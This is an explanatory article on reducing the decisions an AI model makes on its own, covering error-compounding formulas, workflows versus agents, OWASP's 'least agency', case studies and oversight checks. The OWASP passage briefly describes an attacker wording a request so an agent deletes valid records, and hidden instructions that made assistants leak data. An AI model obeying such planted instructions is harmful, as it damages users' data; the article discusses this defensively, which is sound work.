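# Reducing the number of decisions an AI system makes on its own, as a safety design principle

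## What the principle says and where it comes from

Developers who build software on an AI model must decide whether the model, ordinary code or a person makes each choice. One safety principle is to leave as few of those choices as possible to the model alone. The principle applies to almost any use of AI, but current discussion mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text, because companies now connect them to email accounts, databases and payment systems, where an answer can lead to an action.

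When a customer writes to a shop's refund desk, for example, the shop has to decide whether the message is a refund request, which order it concerns, whether the shop's policy covers it, how much to pay, and how to word the reply. An LLM could do all of that. Or it could only read the message and write the reply, while a database lookup finds the order, a few lines of code apply the policy, and a clerk approves any payment above a certain sum. Both versions can use the same model, but the second gives it far fewer chances to cause a wrong payment that nobody notices.

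### The argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the case for the principle runs like this:

1. A model gets some share of its decisions wrong.
2. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a mistake made early becomes the input to whatever comes next.
3. Nobody looks at most of the steps in between.
4. Therefore a system in which the model makes fewer decisions on its own has fewer places where an error can start and travel on unseen.

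Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, uses a hypothetical scenario from network defence to show how one AI system's error can spread. The system mistakes harmless traffic for the start of an attack. The systems downstream treat its alert as authoritative, run their automated responses, and shut down parts of the network that nobody was attacking. Nothing else malfunctions after the first mistake, because every later system responds sensibly to what it received.

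*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses the term "governability" for how far people can detect a model's errors before the model commits to an output, and correct them afterwards. Output filters and human review both need time to catch a mistake. A chatbot's reader has that time, because a bad answer stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. A system that acts on its own output immediately leaves no time for anyone to check it. The kind of damage also changes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI for running computer networks, lists the main harms as wasted time and misleading explanations when a model only advises, and as unsafe changes and late rollbacks when it can act. The paper describes this as a qualitative rule, not a measurement.

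This conclusion is only about the number of places where an error can start, and fewer places need not mean fewer errors. Suppose the shop replaces the model's reading of the refund policy with a coded rule, and the programmer gets the rule wrong. The shop now has one fewer model decision but a mistake in every case the rule touches. Or suppose a clerk is assigned to review each payment and approves them all without reading them. The argument for safety therefore also has to assume that whatever takes over a decision makes it at least as well as the model did, or fails in a way that somebody will notice. Most of the real disagreement about the principle is over this assumption.

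### The terms

A *model decision* is a point where the model's output determines which of several things happens next, such as classifying the customer's message as a refund request. Wording the reply is mostly not a model decision if code has already fixed the outcome and the amount.

An *autonomous decision* is a model decision that takes effect before any person or independent check has examined it. An *unchecked error* is a wrong decision that no person, rule or test catches before it takes effect. A designer can therefore reduce the number of autonomous decisions in two ways, by taking decisions away from the model or by adding a check before the model's decisions take effect.

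A *decision support system* informs or recommends, and a person is supposed to make the decision. Such a system nominally makes no autonomous decisions, but this holds in practice only if the person examines its recommendations. If a person approves a recommendation without examining it, it takes effect just as the model produced it.

### Workflows and agents

How many decisions a model makes depends a good deal on what controls the order of the steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, classifies systems by this difference. It was published in December 2024 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In a *workflow*, code written in advance determines the order in which the model and its tools are used, and the model works only within those steps. In an *agent*, the model chooses the next step, the tool to use, and when to stop.

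A workflow can still contain many model decisions. In a pattern that the guide calls routing, a model sorts incoming messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and code passes each to the matching process. If the model sorts a message wrongly, the wrong process handles it, however well that process works. But a designer can find the model decisions in a workflow by reading the code, whereas an agent makes new ones at every turn. Nobody knows beforehand how many turns an agent will take, so builders often cap the number.

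The guide advises looking for "the simplest solution possible", accepting that this may mean building neither a workflow nor an agent, and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. Safety is only part of the reasoning. The guide mentions "the potential for compounding errors", but also that agents are slower and cost more. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also says that a good agent checks its work against its surroundings as it goes, which is a reason to doubt that early errors always carry forward. A coding agent that runs the tests, for example, can discover that its last change broke something. Such checks help where the surroundings give a clear answer, but a shop's payment system will show only that a refund went through, not whether the customer was owed one.

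Anthropic has not revised the advice in the guide. In December 2024, Simon Willison quoted the sentence about the simplest solution in *Building effective agents*, a blog note on the original. A later version of the guide, updated to mention Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, models from the autumn of 2025, still contains that sentence. Anthropic's undated ebook, *Building Effective AI Agents*, is also built around the question of when a simple prompt is not enough and an agent becomes necessary.

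### Older ideas from engineering

The reasoning is much older than LLMs. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule of *least privilege* in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or a break-in. A few years later Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued that chemical plants should keep smaller amounts of dangerous material on site instead of adding more protective equipment around it. His slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak", and engineers call the approach *inherently safer design*. Taking a decision away from a model fits this approach better than adding a reviewer, which is more like adding an alarm. The comparison is imperfect, because a chemical the plant no longer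 stores is gone, but someone or something else still has to make the decision. A closer parallel is another of Kletz's methods, replacing a hazardous material with a less hazardous one, which still has hazards of its own.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, has applied the idea to AI agents. In December 2025, it published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents (OWASP, 2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, presented the list as a response to past incidents, including some in which hidden instructions made AI assistants leak data. The list came with a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as granting agents only the minimum autonomy that safe, bounded tasks require. HUMAN Security's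 *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), a post by a vendor of bot-detection software, says agents should have only as much autonomy as the business problem justifies. It adds that builders also need to see what their agents do, since otherwise they restrict features without knowing where the harm still occurs.

Least agency covers risks that least privilege does not. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker words a request so that the agent mistakes valid records for old ones and deletes them. The agent stays within its permissions, because deleting old records is its job. The attack works because the model decides what "old" means, and a cut-off date in the code would have taken that decision away from it.

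### Two teaching systems

Two assistants for university database courses apply the principle, and the papers on both include enough detail to show where it falls short.

Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, built a chatbot that answers students' questions in a French-language course on designing databases for business analysis. Most such chatbots let the LLM choose what to teach and in what form, but this one makes those choices in code wherever it can. A word-matching routine looks for signs of five intentions: the student wants a definition, an explanation, an illustration, a comparison, or the name of something the student has described. A telling verb scores three points and a telling sentence pattern scores five, and an intention needs at least three points to count. A second routine finds which of 43 course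 concepts the question mentions. Each intention has a recipe, drawn from the instructor's own practice, that specifies which passages of course text to fetch and in what order to present them. If a student asks what a natural key is, the code fetches the definition of "natural key", the definition of the broader concept "key", and a note on the difference from a "business key", and the LLM then writes the answer.

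The LLM makes a decision only when the routines cannot. If they find no clear intention, or find several, the LLM resolves the ambiguity. If they cannot identify the concept, it picks one, but only from the course's list. The motive closely matches the argument above. A wrong intention or concept, the authors write, "propagates silently through retrieval and prompt construction", and the student gets the wrong lesson with no sign of the error.

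Brisson and colleagues tested the rule-based routines on 195 questions that 24 students had asked over three weeks, and compared them with free LLMs at matching each question to the right intention and concept. When the rules produced a match, it was correct 73% of the time, against 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the LLMs. But the rules produced no match for 133 of the questions (68%), 37 of which were small talk or off topic and should not have been matched. The published rates imply 41 correct and 15 wrong matches for the rules, and 138 correct and 92 wrong for Gemini. The rules made fewer errors mostly by making fewer decisions. The comparison of percentages also favours the rules, because they answered the questions with the plainest wording while Gemini attempted nearly all of them. Requests for an explanation made up 44% of what students asked, and the rules recognised 9%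 of them.

Running the rules first and calling the LLM only when they gave no answer scored 63.5, against 67.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone, on a 100-point scale that combines how many matches were correct with how many of the expected ones the system found. The rules got some questions wrong that Gemini would have got right. The paper argues that a refusal does little harm in tutoring, because the student can rephrase, while a wrong answer misleads. That seems fair for this setting, but it supports declining to answer when unsure, which a model can also do. The study did not grade the chatbot's finished answers, so nobody knows how much of the difference students would have noticed. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now, and a current one would probably widen the gap.

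The second system leaves the model one very large decision. *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (Riazi and Rooshenas, 2027) describes an assistant for students who draw entity-relationship diagrams, which show the things a database must record and how they relate. Students used it in a database course in the summer of 2026. A student selects one relationship in the diagram and asks for feedback. The LLM, GPT-4o, compares that part of the diagram with the assignment and the educator's marking guide, and produces a diagnosis that the student does not see. A sequence set by the educator then controls how much the student is told. The student first gets general questions that the educator wrote, then a templated question about the diagram, then a hint that withholds the correction, and finally a conversation in which the model may recommend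 a specific change. The student can stop and revise after any stage.

The staging sometimes kept the model's errors from reaching students. In one case the model wrongly concluded that a relationship did not need a certain constraint, but the student had only reached the first stage and saw the educator's accurate explanation of the concept instead of the bad advice. In other cases students saw the wrong claim and changed their diagrams to match it. Riazi and Rooshenas acknowledge that if the model picks the wrong concept at the start, even the educator's own questions can mislead. They also acknowledge that if the model misses an error, the student skips the early stages and receives confirmation that the work is fine. The model found no error in 133 of the 383 feedback episodes, and they did not measure how many of those verdicts were right. Their main result, that 71% of the relevant revisions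 students made followed the hidden diagnosis at least in part, does not measure accuracy either, because it counts agreement with wrong diagnoses as well as right ones.

The educator had taken most of the teaching decisions, by number, away from the model. But the model still made the diagnosis, which came first, so every later stage depended on it.

### What builders do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, and they use "agent" broadly, to include workflows. Sixteen of the 20 teams had built structured workflows, in which the sequence of tasks is fixed in advance. One system, which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies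 risks, and the model can choose how to proceed only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in a sandbox, with automated checks before anything reached the live system. Of the 60 systems with survey data on steps, 68% ran about ten or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Interviewed teams said they limited autonomy deliberately to keep their systems reliable.

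The sample is skewed in several ways. The researchers started with their own professional network and expanded from there, the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and the survey was distributed largely through events connected with Berkeley, where many of the researchers work. Six of the 20 cases were pilots. All of the evidence comes from builders' unaudited accounts of their own systems, and Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also cannot show that the constraints made anything safer. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark to test against, and the researchers looked for systems that were already in use, so the study provides little evidence about constrained systems that failed before reaching that stage.

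The limits on steps also date from 2025, and models have improved since. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites an outside estimate from late 2026 that the best models can complete tasks that take a person 30 to 40 hours. But he calculates from AI companies' own data that on real internal work they reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

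## How an error in one decision reaches the next

Even a small error rate adds up over a long run, which is one reason so many builders limit their agents to a handful of steps. Simple arithmetic shows how much a designer gains by removing decisions, checking them, or handing them to something other than the model. This arithmetic assumes that errors in different decisions are independent, which experiments on language models only partly support.

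### The basic formula

Number the decisions in a run from 1 to n. Decision i is wrong with probability eᵢ. Before it takes effect, a check examines it and stops a share cᵢ of the wrong ones, which is the check's *catch rate*. (With no check, cᵢ is zero.) An error gets through only if the decision is wrong and the check misses it, and the probability of that is eᵢ(1 − cᵢ). If the decisions fail independently, the chance of a clean run, meaning one with no unchecked error anywhere, is the product over all the decisions:

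P(clean run) = [1 − e₁(1 − c₁)] × [1 − e₂(1 − c₂)] × … × [1 − eₙ(1 − cₙ)]

This treats a misspelt name and a payment to the wrong person as equally bad. To tell them apart, let hᵢ be the harm that an unchecked error in decision i does:

Expected harm ≈ e₁(1 − c₁)h₁ + e₂(1 − c₂)h₂ + … + eₙ(1 − cₙ)hₙ

The sum is approximate because harms do not always add up. Two mistakes about the same refund, for example, may cost a shop no more than one. Unlike the product, the sum can be used even when the errors are not independent. The error rates must come from the running system, where some of the inputs are already wrong. A team that tests each decision separately, on correct inputs, will usually underestimate these rates.

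### One system, four designs

Suppose a system makes 20 model decisions in each run, and each is wrong 1% of the time. Here are four ways to build it:

| Design | Calculation | Clean runs | Unchecked errors per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 model decisions, no checks | 0.99²⁰ | 81.8% | 200 |
| 5 model decisions, no checks, and the other 15 gone | 0.99⁵ | 95.1% | 50 |
| 20 model decisions, with checks that catch 90% of errors | 0.999²⁰ | 98.0% | 20 |
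| 5 model decisions, and 15 unchecked rules that are wrong 3% of the time | 0.99⁵ × 0.97¹⁵ | 60.2% | 500 |

In the first design, the model makes 20 decisions with a 1% error rate on each, and nearly one run in five contains a mistake that nobody catches. Cutting the model's decisions to five removes most of those mistakes, but only if the other 15 are eliminated or handled by something that never gets them wrong. In the last design, coded rules make those 15 decisions, and each rule is a little less accurate than the model. That system produces two and a half times as many errors as the first design, even though the model makes only a quarter as many decisions.

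Replacing a model's decision reduces errors only if the replacement's error rate, after any checks, is lower than the model's error rate after its own checks. If the model is wrong 1% of the time and neither is checked, a rule that replaces it must be wrong less than 1% of the time. If a check already catches 90% of the model's errors, an unchecked rule must be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The third design keeps all 20 decisions and still produces more clean runs than the one with five. As a rule of thumb, a check that catches some share of the errors in every decision helps about as much as removing that share of the decisions, so catching 75% of the errors in 20 decisions is about as good as cutting them to five. The 90% in the table is only an assumption, and a human reviewer in a hurry may catch far fewer errors. A designer can also combine the two methods, and five decisions with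 90% checks give 99.5% clean runs.

Choosing a design by its number of decisions or its share of runs without errors can lead to the wrong choice, because the harm formula can rank designs differently. Suppose each of 20 decisions has a 1% chance of error. An error in any of the first 19 costs the shop £1, and an error in the last, which releases the payment, costs £500. The expected cost is £5.19 per run, £5 of it from the payment decision. Removing 15 of the £1 decisions saves 15p per run and raises the share of runs without errors from 81.8% to 95.1%. Keeping all 20 and adding a check that catches 90% of errors in the payment decision saves £4.50 per run, but raises that share only to 82.5%.

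### When errors come in clusters

The clean-run figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In the first design, 20 decisions are each wrong 1% of the time. If no two errors ever fell in the same run, 80% of runs would be clean. If all the errors fell in the same runs, 99% would be. The figure for independent errors, 81.8%, is near the bottom of that range, so when errors cluster, the formula overestimates how many runs go wrong.

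Errors probably do cluster in practice. A confusing message from a customer makes it harder to classify the request, find the order and apply the policy. Rule failures can cluster too. If all 15 rules in the last design failed on the same 3% of customers, about 92% of runs would be clean instead of 60%, but those customers would get a wrong result every time they wrote in. A bad rule can also affect far more than 3% of the people it covers, as some public benefits systems have shown.

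### When one error causes another

The errors in those examples have a common cause. One error can also cause another, either because a later step uses a wrong result as input or because the model becomes more likely to make mistakes after making one.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these effects with a task that was hard only because it was long. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to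 produce that result, well above the model's error rate on the first turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in a conversation with made-up ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the models' accuracy at turn 100. Conversation length accounted for some of the decline, since smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was right. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They attribute this to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the likeliest way. When the text already contains many mistakes, the likeliest continuation includes another.

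Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but even these large models got worse as the planted errors increased. The exceptions were Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the result. Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025, though this test covered only one family of thinking models.

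The test does not show whether thinking models recover from their errors, because the study counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is wrong. A model that is immune to self-conditioning avoids one source of new errors but can still carry a wrong total to the end of the run.

Self-conditioning hardly changes how many runs are clean, because a clean run contains no uncaught errors for the model to imitate. But after one mistake, the model is likely to make more in the same run, which raises the expected harm. The model may also imitate a wrong answer that a check rejected but left in the conversation, so it seems sensible to delete rejected answers from the history.

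Sinha and colleagues found that models kept going for longer when shown only the last few turns, although this works only when the latest state contains everything the next step needs. When asked to recheck their total at every turn, some models improved at first and then ran out of room in the conversation, while the thinking models hardly improved and often failed at the recheck itself. The formula should therefore use a low catch rate for model self-review until somebody has measured it.

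Adding up numbers is very different from real work, but the researchers also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective. An agent can also repeat a mistake because it does not know what else to do.

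### A half-life for agents

Researchers can also test the formula by measuring how success falls as whole tasks get longer, without tracking individual steps. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long people took to do the same work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple model fitted the results roughly as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

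This is the product formula with minutes in place of decisions. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part fails the whole task, and that the agents he looked at were not good at recovering from mistakes.

Under this model, an agent can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of an hour would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. A team can lose less work to errors by dividing a one-hour job into six ten-minute parts, with a good check after each. This agent would get each part right 89% of the time, and when a check caught an error, the agent would have to repeat only ten minutes of work instead of the whole job.

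The evidence for a constant failure rate has never been very strong. Ord judged the fit by eye and asked for a proper statistical comparison. His model predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes half the time are about three times as long as those it completes 80% of the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that they are four to six times as long.

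Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that survived the early steps of a long run would be fairly safe afterwards. But Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish this. If every task has a constant risk per minute but some tasks are riskier than others, agents tend to fail early on the riskier tasks, so the long tasks they complete are mostly the less risky ones. The average risk then appears to fall with task length, even though the risk within each task stays constant.

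Running the same task twice can help show whether the risk of failure changes during the task. If the risk is constant, the chance that both runs succeed is the same as the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. Two successes should be less likely than that if the risk falls during the task, and more likely if it rises. When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, the results for the five leading models in the first release suggested that the risk rises. In a later release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The same pattern would also appear if human time were a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Zhao's method depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and he thinks that settling the matter will take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

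*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varies the number of steps directly, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step, as the formula predicts. In the other eight, success dropped sharply past a certain length, and strong models were almost perfect up to that point. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. When the decline is steady, removing any decision helps a little. If success instead drops sharply at 50 steps, cutting a task from 60 steps to 40 could make a failing system work, while cutting it from 20 to five would gain almost nothing.

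*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, still lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks. The survey also repeatedly finds that the surrounding software, which handles memory, retries and tools, often limits an agent more than the model does. The product formula is therefore a reasonable baseline for comparing designs, as long as the team then measures how its own system behaves.

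### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of a million model decisions completed without a mistake, using gpt-4.1-mini, a model that was small and cheap even in 2025. This suggests that extra decisions don't always make a system less safe.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, calls the model separately for each move. Each call gives the model a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has come up three more times than any other.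 Before counting, it discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such answers were more often wrong.

The mathematics shows why voting is so powerful. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers happen to agree with each other, which is the worst case, then the correct answer wins by k votes with probability

pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

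MAKER's model had an error rate of roughly one in a thousand on short answers. At that rate, a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole run to about 0.1%. In the earlier example of 20 decisions that are each wrong 1% of the time, a lead of only two votes would keep 99.8% of runs free of errors.

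Meyerson and colleagues address the objection that splitting a task into a million calls creates a million places for it to fail. They reply that small steps make the voting affordable, because votes count only if they match, and two answers of a hundred moves each will seldom match exactly. By their calculation, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, whereas the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows only with the logarithm of the total number of moves. For this puzzle, many small decisions were easier to check than a few large ones. That counts against the principle if the principle means only making fewer decisions, but it fits the formula, because a catch rate close to 100% can outweigh an enormous number of decisions.

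The puzzle suited the method, though, because each step had one correct answer, the program could compare answers exactly, and the researchers supplied the strategy. They also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. Under this principle, a designer who needed the puzzle solved should write that code instead of calling a model.

Voting also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The danger is greater with a refund policy. If the policy is ambiguous and the model tends to misread it, asking again will produce more votes for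 the wrong reading. Majority voting also helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their running-total task.

### Errors in groups of agents

Voting was useful in MAKER because each call produced its answer without access to the others. In many other systems, agents read each other's work, which can destroy the independence that voting needs. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that larger models in a group reached near-total agreement and corrected almost none of each other's errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It attributes this to the larger models' more persuasive explanations, which make the others more likely to defer. If that holds generally, an answer that three agents agree on after a discussion may be little more reliable than one agent's answer.

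*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies much the same formula to groups of agents. If several agents work on separate parts of a task and any uncaught error spoils the result, a group of n agents fails at most n times as often as a single agent. A coordinator that catches some errors lowers the failure rate. The paper cites measured "error amplification" of 17.2 times for agents without a coordinator and 4.4 times for agents with one.

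Those figures match the ones in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which covered 260 combinations of model, test and team structure. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each the same total computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and cross-checks the results.

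The figure of 17.2 for independent teams is an estimate, taken from logs of the runs, of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as single agents, which would be impossible because single agents already failed 53% of the time. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and centralised teams 54%. On the measure that compares actual failures, Kim and colleagues give ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of the teams, the measure of extra work had no statistically significant effect on performance by itself, although its effect did depend on how well a single agent already did at the task. The figure is also not evidence that errors pass from one agent to the next, since agents in an independent team never see each other's work.

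The coordinator in centralised teams did catch errors. Agents in these teams left out facts they already had in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 16.8%. But centralised teams did no better overall than single agents, because coordination caused other problems that cancelled the gain on average. They also took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

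The effect depended heavily on the task. Centralised teams scored 81% higher than single agents on financial analysis, where agents could study news and company filings in parallel. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in Minecraft, by between 39% and 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item, while a centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

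The Towers of Hanoi is just as sequential as those planning tasks, yet splitting it into a million pieces worked. The hand-offs most likely explain the difference. MAKER passed the exact position of every disk to the next call, and ordinary code controlled the order. The teams in Kim and colleagues' study had to compress what they knew into messages to each other, on a fixed budget. Dividing a task into smaller decisions makes each one easier to check, but it also adds hand-offs, and an incomplete hand-off can introduce an error.

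### Where a check has to go

Checking every decision takes a lot of work, and Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) argue in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that it is often unnecessary. A coding agent may write the same function differently on different days. If both versions pass the tests and connect to the rest of the program in the same way, the difference doesn't affect anything later.

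One proposal is to let the model work freely within a bounded stage of the process and treat everything it produces there as provisional. At the end of the stage, the result enters the official record that later stages build on only if it passes a check. The check can be a set of tests, a rule or a person's approval, but the team has to define the conditions before the run starts and keep them fixed. The next stage then starts from a checked result, so an earlier mistake can spread only if the check missed it.

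How long a model can work between checks depends mainly on what it is able to do in that time. A check at the end comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or moved money, so Mandl and colleagues say that effects nobody can reverse or compensate for may need a check before they happen. In the refund shop, a model could classify the message, look for the order and draft the reply in any sequence, as long as the check came before the payment.

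## Listing a system's decisions and ranking them

A team has to know which decisions a model makes before it can check them or remove some of them. A *decision inventory* is a written list of every model decision in a system, with the consequences and checks for each. A workflow's code shows most of these decisions, but for an agent the team has to list kinds of decision instead, such as which tool to call next.

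### Finding the decisions

A team can start by listing the system's effects on the world, such as the emails it sends, the payments it releases and the records it changes. The team works backwards from each effect and notes every point where a different model output would have changed the result. Then it traces the output of each model call forwards to every step that uses it.

Safety engineers have long used fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), and *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that contains machine-learned models, applies both to AI. Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. FMEA starts from each component and traces the consequences of each way it could fail. Fault tree analysis suits failures that people already fear, while FMEA is better at finding new ones. An inventory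 of a system's decisions resembles an FMEA table, which has a row for each way a component can fail and columns for the effects, causes, means of detection and remedies.

Working forwards often reveals a decision in a step that seems to involve none. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) describes an invoice tracker built on n8n, a platform where users connect apps and AI models by drawing a diagram. Someone uploads an invoice, software turns the image into text, and a Claude model extracts details such as the vendor, the total and the amount due. Code then uses those details to look for duplicates, compare the invoice with existing records and choose what happens to it next, so a misread total can send the invoice to the wrong place even though the model seems only to copy out facts. The code repairs bad formatting and sends ambiguous cases to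 a person, but it does not fully check the extracted details against the original invoice.

Other decisions are easy to miss because they leave little trace. A model's choice of search terms determines what evidence every later step will have, and when it writes a summary, it decides what to leave out. An agent also chooses which tool to call and with what settings, and a search limited to this year's records can look just like a complete one. It also decides when it has searched enough and whether to ask for help. It makes that last decision in every case, but the log may show only the cases in which it asked.

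Engineers look for this kind of gap with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), which, like Kletz's work on safer design, originated at ICI. They check each component against a fixed list of guidewords, including "no", "part of", "as well as", "other than" and "late". For a summary of a patient's record, "part of" suggests missing evidence, "as well as" suggests a claim that is not in the record, and "other than" suggests another patient's details. Some guidewords make no sense for a given component. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that none of these methods can guarantee a complete list.

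### Sorting them by stage

Sorting the entries by stage helps to show what is missing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an option, and acting on it. A first draft of an inventory will probably have many entries for the last two stages and few for the first two. That usually means the team has overlooked some early decisions, since a model must gather and interpret information before it can recommend an option.

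At each stage, the amount of automation can range from none to complete. For selecting and acting, the paper uses a ten-level scale that goes back to 1978 work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

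A system can be at different levels for different stages. Suppose a program searches and summarises a patient's record without supervision, then waits for a doctor to approve its suggestion. It is fully automatic for gathering and analysing but only at level 5 for selecting. Its makers could truthfully say that a doctor makes the final decision, but that describes only one of the four stages. Critics have also objected that the scale treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control, which it need not be. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

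### What to record for each decision

Each entry needs enough detail for the team to compare it with the others:

- how often the model makes the decision
- how much harm a wrong one does
- whether anyone can reverse the effect
- who would notice the mistake, and how soon
- what check exists already, and roughly what share of errors it catches

An average error rate can hide the fact that errors fall mostly on one group. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If errors are likely to fall on one group, the entry should name that group.

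Designers can make some decisions easier to reverse. For instance, a company that automatically picks clothes for its customers can offer free returns. But some decisions have permanent effects, and those have to be checked before they are carried out.

Teams are likely to be too optimistic about who would notice a mistake. In *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (2022), Caetano, Davis and colleagues point out that when staff deal with customers directly, customers usually complain immediately about an unacceptable result. An automated system may have no good way to receive complaints, and people may not bother to complain if they expect nothing to change. "The customer would tell us" is therefore a weak entry unless the customer can recognise the mistake and reach somebody who can fix it.

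The simplest way to rank the entries is with the harm formula from the previous section, which multiplies how often a decision goes wrong by the share of errors the check misses and by the harm each missed error does. A team that cannot put numbers on these can use a grid. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) rate a system's influence on a decision and the consequences of a mistake as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of risk. The consequences rating depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, and whether anyone could detect the error before it does harm. Automated loan approval rates high on both and is therefore high risk, while appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequences, which makes it low to medium risk.

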